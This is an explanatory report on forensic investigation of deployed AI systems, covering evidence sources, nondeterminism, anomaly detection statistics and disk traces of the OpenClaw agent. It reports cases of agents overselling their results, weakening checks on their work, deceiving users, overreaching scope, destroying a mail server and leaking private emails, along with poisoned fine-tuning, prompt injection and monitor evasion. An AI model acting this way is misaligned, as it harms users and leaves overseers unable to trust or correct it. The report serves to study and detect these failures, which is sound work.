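# Behavioural analysis and forensic investigation of AI systems in production

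## What is a forensic investigation of an AI system?

A forensic investigation of an AI system is an inquiry, after something has gone wrong, into what the system did, why, and who or what was responsible. It differs from ordinary troubleshooting mainly in the standard its findings must meet, because a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract may challenge them. The field is called AI forensics. It draws on behavioural analysis, which studies a system's inputs, outputs and actions across many uses, because some incidents show up only as a pattern over many conversations.

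Many of these systems are now products built around a language model. The model is only one part of the product, so a fault that appears to come from the model may come from somewhere else.

### The parts of a deployed system

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training on data. It takes in text and outputs text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model has no memory between calls and cannot run anything itself. Apart from what training has left in the weights, the model can use only its context window, which is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the contents of this window: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, outside data,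 and the messages so far. Some of the outside data may come from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which the software copies passages that look relevant to the user's question.

Tools are programs such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and puts the result into the context window for the next round. A language model that works towards a goal by repeating this process is an agent. Usage of "harness" varies. Hugging Face distinguishes it from the "scaffold", meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The wider sense is more useful to an investigator, who has to examine all of it anyway.

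An agent's short-term memory is what stays in the context window during a run, while its long-term memory is stored in files or a database, from which the harness retrieves pieces when they seem useful. The harness also removes material from the context window. When a conversation nears the window's limit, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has the model summarise the history, then opens a new window with the summary and the five most recently used files. After that, the agent works from a different text than the one a user would see by scrolling back.

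Finally, there are the logs, which the harness and the servers write if somebody has switched logging on. For an agent, the most useful record is usually the transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls and results of one run from start to finish. If the operator keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Investigators still need to check the transcript against what actually happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

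### Two meanings of "AI forensics"

In this report, "AI forensics" means investigating cases in which an AI system is itself part of the matter under inquiry. Much of the literature uses the phrase for the use of AI to help investigators sort evidence or spot doctored images. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) calls that work "AI for forensics" and keeps "AI forensics" for the meaning used here. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) observes that research still mostly treats AI as the examiner's assistant and seldom as a source of evidence.

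Baggili and Behzadan (2019) named the field in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* and gave the first working definition of AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted an investigation to establish the sequence of events, where the failure occurred, whether anyone had acted maliciously, who was responsible and whether anybody could have prevented it. For the standard of proof they looked to the American courts, which ask whether an expert's method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Few methods for examining a language model would do well on the error-rate criterion.

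Staeves and colleagues object that the 2019 definition leaves out systems that have not failed. A chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended may hold evidence of a crime its user planned. The objection seems right, and a similar one applies to incidents, because a model can produce harmful output without an attack or a malfunction. An investigator who assumes a failure from the start may search for one that never happened.

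In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) considered how an examiner could establish whether an AI system caused an event at all. In their invented case, a delivery drone drops a parcel on a person, and its owner is suspected of having retrained its image recognition to trigger a drop at the sight of a person as well as a landing pad. They trained 30 small image-recognition networks without tampering, 30 with the attacker's images in place of the legitimate trigger images, and 30 with the attacker's images added to the legitimate ones. Overall error was 44% in all three groups, so a general accuracy test could not tell them apart. On the legitimate trigger images alone, error was 40% for the untampered networks, 99% where the attacker had replaced images, and 42% where the attacker had added them, so this test exposed only the replacement. To detect the added images, an examiner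 had to search other images for ones that wrongly triggered the drop and look at which internal units responded to them. The networks were weak and the case was fictitious, but in general a system can pass the obvious checks and still have caused the event.

### How it differs from monitoring, auditing and evaluation

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines the field by three conditions: the investigation takes place after an incident, its findings must withstand outside challenge, and the investigator can rarely access the whole system.

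Monitoring, which engineers also call observability, runs all the time and supplies much of the raw material for an investigation. But its logs are meant to keep a service running, and they usually lack a chain of custody, which is a documented history of who held the evidence and whether anyone altered it. Auditing is as rigorous as forensics. Companies audit systems throughout their life, sometimes because of an accident, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun are a little too restrictive in placing auditing before deployment. The better distinction is probably that auditors check whether a system meets some standard, while investigators try to establish what happened on a particular occasion.

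Pre-release evaluation is further from forensic investigation. In Anthropic's account, an automated evaluation gives the system an input, grades the output and runs during development without real users. It measures how often the system succeeds or fails. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, for example, will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time. That is useful to know before release, but it does not explain why the agent failed with a particular customer on a particular day. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has a similar limitation because its methods mostly aim to explain how a model behaves in general and were not designed to reconstruct one past event from evidence under custody.

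Governance by design means building rules, limits and records into a system so that compliance depends less on later enforcement. The law article *Saving Governance-By-Design* defines it more broadly, as "the purposeful effort to use technology to embed values". Examples include a payment tool that cannot move money without a second person's approval and a log that the operator cannot switch off.

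### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that access should come first in planning any investigation, ahead even of the type of system, because it decides what the investigator can collect and how strong a conclusion the evidence will bear. They distinguish three levels:

- White-box access covers the model's internals and origins: weights, training data, training settings and the process that produced them. The typical holder is the developer.
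- Grey-box access covers the deployment: logs, prompts, the retrieval store, records of tool calls and the configuration, without the weights or training data. A company that builds a service on someone else's model is usually in this position, and it is the most common one.
- Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside, such as timing. A regulator called in afterwards often starts here.

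Real cases are less clear-cut, and an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt. The terms have also changed meaning. In Schneider and Breitinger's earlier paper, white-box access meant having the source code, and grey-box access meant having a compiled model and being able to observe its memory use.

Their hypothetical example is a financial advisory firm that deploys an agent on a third party's model. The agent has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the history of its dealings with customers, and a tool for executing transactions that is guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Several causes are possible. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), corrupted an entry in the retrieval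 store, or put instructions to the agent in a text it was reading (prompt injection). The provider may have changed the model, or the checks on the transaction tool may have been too weak.

The firm has grey-box access. It lines up prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy logs, and reruns what it can. The suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured. The firm can therefore narrow down the possible causes and describe the path through its own system, but it cannot look inside the model, so it has medium confidence in its conclusion.

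The model provider has white-box access and can examine the fine-tuning data. It uses training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to a behaviour, to link the steering to poisoned examples, and it reports this with high confidence. The regulator has only the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and it learns that the provider has already updated the model. It builds a surrogate, a stand-in that imitates the original, and shows that the harmful advice was systematic. Its conclusion is of low confidence because it cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in its input.

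The example shows how one incident can support three different findings, none of them wrong. It is less useful as evidence of how strong those findings would be in practice, because the paper assigns the grades without measuring them. The paper also warns that attribution methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. It offers its workflow as a framework, which nobody has yet tried on a body of real investigations.

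### Why ordinary digital forensics fits poorly

An examiner with a seized laptop copies the disk, computes a digital fingerprint of the copy to prove that it has not changed, and analyses the copy. Another examiner can repeat the analysis on the same copy years later. The established standards already cover evidence that disappears quickly or is spread across many machines, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not suggest discarding those standards. But investigators of AI systems often have nothing stable to re-examine.

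One reason is that outputs vary between runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but the answers still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces this to how servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model and got 80 different answers,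 identical for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Models that reason at length are especially prone to this, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because early rounding differences grow into different chains of thought.

This complicates replay, running a system again under recorded conditions to see whether the behaviour recurs, because a failure to recur proves little. It complicates counterfactual tests even more. In these, the investigator changes one condition and watches for a change in behaviour, but a single pair of runs might have differed anyway. Thinking Machines shows how to remove the batch effect, but this helps only if the operator has adopted the fix, and agents also vary for other reasons. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*,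 Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared disk images taken before and after each action of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file instead. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to random sampling, small differences in what the harness puts into the context window, and outside services whose replies change over time. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same on every run, so the investigator has some stable evidence to work from.

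A provider may also alter a model without notice, or retire it, between the incident and the inquiry, as happened to the regulator in the example. The investigator may then be testing a system that did not cause the harm. Investigators lack version attestation, which is a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it.

The relevant state is also short-lived. The chip's working memory may be overwritten before a request has finished. The context window is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the window it actually used. To decide what to collect first, investigators therefore need an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears.

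Still, much of an AI investigation is ordinary work. Staeves and colleagues catalogued the kinds of evidence an AI system leaves, from planning to use, and found that established methods can handle most of what surrounds the model. They checked their catalogue against the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, which assigned responsibility to both the developer and the safety driver. Of the 30 AI-related items they list from that file, 26 are policies, procedures, audits and similar records, four are inputs or outputs of the driving system, and none is the model itself. This is only one case, and it involved a car rather than a chatbot.

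Still, their advice to treat the model as a last resort fits poorly with the financial example, where the party that can inspect the model's internals makes the most confident finding. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique that reliably connects training choices to a model's later behaviour, and they think explanations drawn from a model's internals would be hard to defend in court until someone can measure how uncertain those explanations are. If they are right, white-box access gives an investigator more to examine, but the field cannot yet assume that it will lead to a high-confidence finding.

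## How is unusual behaviour found in live use?

An investigation can start only once somebody notices a problem. Sometimes a customer complains or a payment goes missing, and the investigator can work back from that event. Other faults are harder to see. The financial agent in the earlier example steered clients towards a fraudulent product for weeks, and any one of those conversations might have passed for ordinary advice. To find such a fault, the operator has to study many conversations together, usually more than its staff could read and often more than its privacy rules let them read.

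### Grouping conversations without reading them

Anthropic published a method for this in 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which language models read the conversations and human analysts see only descriptions of groups. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is a "facet". The instructions tell the model to leave out anything private.
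2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. The software discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts, since a very small group could point to a person.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary. A further check by a model removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information.
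5. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a tree or a map. They can colour it by another facet, for example the share of conversations in which the model refused.

To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no final cluster contained private information. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 10 million would have cost roughly $5,000 at 2024 prices.

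The 94% figure measures how well Clio recognises the topic of a conversation, but an investigator usually wants to know how the model behaved. In the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic advises outside researchers not to cite the accuracy figures in support of findings about the model's conduct or the user's mood, because the 2024 tests did not validate questions about either.

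When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the size thresholds and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Used this way, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on one topic and spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, because in both cases it could not list in advance everything that might go wrong.

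Clio protects privacy with a series of imperfect filters that offer no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy on synthetic medical chats. By planting their own conversations, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic had judged such planting impractical, partly because an outsider would not know when conversations were sampled or what the researchers were asking. Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to attack the published data, and the team could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues respond that this audit assumed too weak an attacker, especially now that Anthropic is opening the system to more researchers.

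Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a similar but stricter pipeline built on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be nearly as likely with or without any one person's data. Google has since applied it to requests for AI-generated images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The guarantee can make rare faults harder to find, because a method that hides any single conversation will also tend to hide a behaviour that occurs in only a handful of them. Clio has much the same weakness, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

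### What later studies found about real use

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies using Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. The groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models), each studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved people handing over work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

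The pilot also showed that the method can easily mislead. The researchers never saw a conversation, so they depended on a model's answers to their questions. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford data because it suspected that a question was badly phrased.

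According to the appendix, a model asked "what did the assistant do wrong here?" will find a fault, however trivial, in every conversation unless the researcher gives it a way to answer "nothing". The instructions for writing cluster titles also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer without a caveat can end up under the heading of overconfidence. About 3% of conversations in the original validation did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use clusters to learn what kinds of behaviour exist, and to count each kind with a classifier that has fixed categories.

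The most informative study of agents so far is probably Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users stop checking every action as they gain experience and instead step in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

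Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models, and had Claude score each call for risk and autonomy. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes that many of the most alarming clusters were security evaluations.

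Anthropic has no reliable way to link a business customer's separate requests into one agent session, so it sees single actions without the sequence they belong to. The customer has only grey-box access but may hold a better record of what its agent did. Anthropic does see the whole sequence in Claude Code sessions. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 of these, but they came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

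### Baselines and drift

To tell whether behaviour is unusual, operators need a baseline, a record of how often the system normally does things such as refuse a request, call a certain tool or return an error. They can then use a drift test to check whether recent figures differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. Suppose a chatbot refused 1,000 of 50,000 sampled requests in a normal week (2.0%) and 1,150 of 50,000 this week (2.3%). The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.09 percentage points. The difference of 0.3 points is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce one this large in about one in a thousand comparisons.

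An operator who tracks a thousand such measures should expect about one alarm like this every week even when nothing has changed, so a single alarm is not conclusive. Overall averages can also hide a fault that affects only some requests, as Anthropic's service faults of 2025 did, so operators need separate baselines for different products, languages and server groups. Each extra baseline adds another test and therefore more false alarms.

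A real shift may still come from the users rather than the system. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suspects this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Investigators can separate the two explanations by sending the system the same set of requests every day. If the answers to those also change, by more than the random variation between runs, the system has changed.

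OpenAI uses a more elaborate version before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how its researchers take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details and the last reply, and have the new model write that reply. Because the inputs are the same, any difference in how often a behaviour occurs must come from the model or from chance. After release, the company takes the same measurement on live conversations and compares the results, as The Decoder explains in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcome, so that result is more convincing than the other three, which they worked out in retrospect. The estimates were informative, and better than those from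 conversations chosen for being difficult.

Drift tests can only find a problem if somebody has chosen the right thing to measure. OpenAI was not tracking flattery when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in 2025. To find faults that nobody has named yet, OpenAI uses models to search past conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged as the conversation goes on. The models then assess whether ChatGPT contributed. Users may become upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the results are leads for further checking.

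### Why most alarms are false

Once an operator knows which behaviour to look for, it can run a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as showing the behaviour or not. The two measures of its accuracy are recall, the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of other conversations it flags. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all the flagged conversations can be false alarms even if both figures are excellent.

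Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, and a behaviour occurs in one of every 100,000, giving 100 real cases. A classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 conversations. The share of flagged conversations that are real cases is then 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000), or about 0.9%. This share is low because the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurred in one conversation in 100, more than 90% of the conversations flagged by the same classifier would be real cases.

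A second review of the flagged conversations changes the picture, because it starts from 10,095 conversations instead of 10 million. Suppose a slower and more careful model confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | none yet | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
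| After the second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

People can read 186 conversations in a few days, but 14 of the 100 real cases are no longer among them. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If both are similar models and the second confirms 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 false alarms remain and only 4% of all remaining alarms are real.

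Alarm counts are also poor estimates of frequency. In this example, using the raw count would put the behaviour in one of every 1,000 conversations, a hundred times the true rate. Recall is even harder to check. The classifier missed five cases among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about two million of them to expect to find one. Developers therefore have to estimate recall for rare behaviours from examples they have constructed or already know about, which may not resemble the cases the classifier misses.

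Results from Anthropic's own classifiers suggest that 95% recall may be too optimistic. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare the classifiers' flags with a separate model's score for how worrying each conversation was. The two broadly agreed across clusters (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, as well as job applications, probably because CVs are full of personal details.

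### What it means to find nothing

Operators often report searching for a behaviour and finding no cases. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So zero cases in 3,000 conversations means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 conversations without a case.

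Few published samples are much bigger than that. OpenAI estimates the live rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour from around 200,000 or more conversations per model. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear twice on average in a sample of 200,000, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. OpenAI acknowledges this limit by recommending sampled traffic for risks above a certain prevalence and purpose-built tests for rare but severe ones.

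The formula assumes a random sample, independent cases and a detector that misses nothing. The last assumption is usually the weakest. OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use internally. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a model reviews each session, including the agent's reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to people. Out of tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity went to human review, and none reached the highest level.

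If a perfect monitor found no cases of the most severe conduct in 10 million runs, the rate of such conduct would be below about three in 10 million. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the bound would double. If it caught almost none, because an agent capable of serious sabotage could also disguise it, OpenAI would learn very little from finding no cases. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by one of the OpenAI researchers involved, raised this problem, noting that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own but that this was an easy test. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise a way past the monitor, and that for now the monitors should catch it planning one in its chain of thought. The researcher added that testing the monitors against deliberate evasion had become a high priority. The reply is reasonable,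 but it does not say what share of cases the monitors catch.

### Rates, catalogues and staged deployments

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has produced one of the few public estimates of how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, its researchers collected 8,600 real sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own use. A model checked each session for "overselling", in which the agent claims more success than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", in which it weakens a check on its work without permission. For each session marked as severe, a different model then argued for an innocent explanation and decided whether the verdict should stand. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

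These figures have a known denominator, which makes them much more useful than a list of anecdotes. However, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break, and many other sessions had no checks to evade. A different mix of users could easily halve or double the rate. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because people used different models for different work.

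METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It held 44 incidents when The Decoder reported on it in July 2026, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and METR's page still gives that count. METR codes each incident on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and a model places the incident within its tier.

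Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even if they looked more closely. METR found no incidents in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

The catalogue gives investigators worked examples of these behaviours, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own capability tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and most of these probably occurred in real use. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, and only three come from OpenAI. This difference probably reflects how much each company disclosed, so it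 is weak evidence about whose agents behave worse. The catalogue contains no cases of agents erasing evidence, but an agent that had done so successfully would be less likely to appear in it. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

METR also concludes that agents "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions when they faced hard tasks. The 44 incidents alone cannot show how often this happened. METR's own test runs are better evidence of frequency, since it knows how many there were, but they may not reflect live use. Catalogues of public reports also make frequency hard to judge. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches open sources for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, because laboratory tests may provoke behaviour that never occurs in practice. This gets closer to real use, but a rise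 in reports could mean more incidents, more users or more people who post about them.

A third approach is to set up agents in realistic conditions and observe them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a live Discord server for two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a command line, and could act without a human approving each action. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to trick them.

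The team reported ten security failures and six cases in which the agents behaved safely. One agent refused to "share" emails that contained bank and medical details, then sent the same emails when a researcher asked it to "forward" them. Another destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret. The same agent accepted an impostor as its owner because the impostor had copied the owner's display name and wrote in a new channel, where the agent had no earlier conversation to check against. But it rejected at least 14 attempts to give it hidden instructions. In another case, an agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to a second agent. It warned the second agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

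The 10 failures in 16 cases are not a reliable estimate of how often such agents fail, because the researchers chose what to try and which cases to write up, many of them were looking for weaknesses, and one agent features in half the cases. The run of refusals is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the 14 attempts had been a random sample of what an attacker might try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 19%. The study provides much stronger evidence of how the failures came about, because Shapira and colleagues published the chat logs and session transcripts alongside the cases. Other people can therefore check, step by step, what an agent received and what it did next.

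## What evidence does a deployed AI system leave, and how is it preserved?

Investigators rarely have a full set of transcripts like the one from *Agents of Chaos*. They usually have only what the system happened to save, and some of the evidence may be lost before anyone notices a problem, so they have to decide quickly what to collect first.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers often follow RFC 3227, an internet guideline that tells them to start with the processor and memory, then move on to disks and finally archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems. It has nine levels, starting with the evidence that disappears soonest:

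| Level | What it can show | How it disappears | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chips | The model's intermediate calculations for a request | The same request or the next one overwrites it | Whoever runs the chips, usually only with capture tools already installed |
| 2. Context window | The exact text the model received | It usually goes when the request ends, unless the software logs it | Whoever runs the software that assembles it or receives it |
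| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | What the agent sent out and got back | It is gone on arrival unless someone is recording | Whoever runs the network, if recording was already on |
| 4. Main memory of the server | The state of the harness and serving software | A shutdown or restart erases it | Whoever administers the machine, though tools for reading it are immature |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, replies and which model handled them | Nobody switched logging on, or the software deletes old entries | The operator and the provider, each for their own servers |
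| 6. Retrieval store | Documents the model may have drawn on | Staff add, remove or re-index documents | The company that runs the store |
| 7. Agent traces and long-term memory | What the agent did and what it had stored | The harness never recorded them, or later entries replace them | Whoever runs the harness |
| 8. Weights | The model itself, for testing | They are stable, but a provider may replace or retire them | Whoever holds the model, usually its developer |
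| 9. Training data and history | Where a behaviour may have come from | This is the most stable level | Usually only the original developer |

One rule is to start with the most volatile evidence the investigator can reach, even if more durable evidence would be more informative, because the durable evidence will probably still be available later.

Individual products may depart from this order. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs for 24 hours, but may clear entries from its list of tasks delegated to helper agents an hour after creating them. The list belongs to level 7 and the logs to level 5, so an investigator who worked down the table would collect the logs first, even though the list entries may disappear sooner. Checking a product's retention settings first can help avoid this mistake.

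Evidence at the top of the table may also last longer than its position suggests. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), each entry corresponds to one input token, so someone who has both the cache and the weights may be able to reconstruct the prompt. Some services move the cache off the chip to other memory or storage, where it could outlast the request.

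Text can also remain in a computer's main memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran open models on their own machines and put a unique random marker in each prompt. After the model had answered, they searched the serving software's memory and found the prompts, because the software had made several copies while processing the request. Clearing the memory removed only some of the copies. Investigators may therefore be able to recover part of an unlogged context window if they capture the memory before the program ends. Both papers are about privacy, though, and a busy commercial server would probably overwrite these copies much sooner than a single-user personal computer.

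### Who holds the useful evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a pattern they call the "volatility reachability inversion". The organisation that first notices the harm is often closest to the short-lived evidence, but has rarely arranged to record it. The model's developer keeps the durable evidence, which is often the best guide to where a fault came from. As a result, the people with the most reason to want an explanation often have trouble getting the evidence for it.

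In the financial example, the advisory firm would not have the poisoned fine-tuning examples. A client who lost money would have even less evidence, perhaps only a copy of their own conversation.

Better recording would save the context windows and tool traffic, but the firm would still need the developer to provide access to the training data, voluntarily or under compulsion. If the incident was caused by malicious instructions in a document in the retrieval store, the firm would learn more from its own store and context logs than from the weights. If the firm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it could examine the weights as well, though usually not the training data.

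### What a personal assistant leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert studied in detail the evidence that OpenClaw, an AI agent, leaves. They first read its source code without running it (static code analysis) to learn where it was likely to store data. They then installed one version on a Debian Linux virtual machine and carried out known actions one at a time, such as setting up the assistant, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it start helper agents.

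After each action, Gruber and Hilgert copied the disk and used a program to list every file or folder that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps since the previous copy. They filtered out background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had done. Because they knew which action had produced each trace, they could build a catalogue that lets an examiner with a seized machine work back from the traces to the actions.

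They sort the traces into five "planes", each covering one aspect of the agent:

- **Reasoning and cognition.** How did the agent interpret a request, and why did it choose a particular tool? The evidence is the reasoning text in the transcripts, along with entries that record any change of model during a session.
- **Identity and configuration.** Which model was the agent using, and what was it able to do? A settings file lists the model, channels and permissions, and automatic backups show earlier settings. Other text files set out the agent's persona and limits.
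- **Knowledge and recall.** What information did the agent have at the time? OpenClaw keeps daily notes, a main memory file, a profile of the user and a searchable index.
- **Communication.** Who contacted the agent, through which channel, and what could they see? Messages that arrive through Telegram, for example, carry the sender's name, account number and the time.
- **Actions and effects.** What did the agent do, and had anyone asked for it? The transcript pairs each tool call with its result, and separate files record scheduled tasks and delegated work.

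The transcripts contribute to all five planes, which makes them the richest single source, but they are easy to misread. A transcript can contain reasoning and tool results that never appeared on the user's screen, so an investigator may overestimate what the user knew. When the main agent delegates a task to a helper, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who missed this could blame a person for a request the main agent made.

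Some traces survive an attempt to remove them. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and takes it off the index. If a tool call appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so restarting the assistant to see how it behaves could destroy the evidence needed for this comparison.

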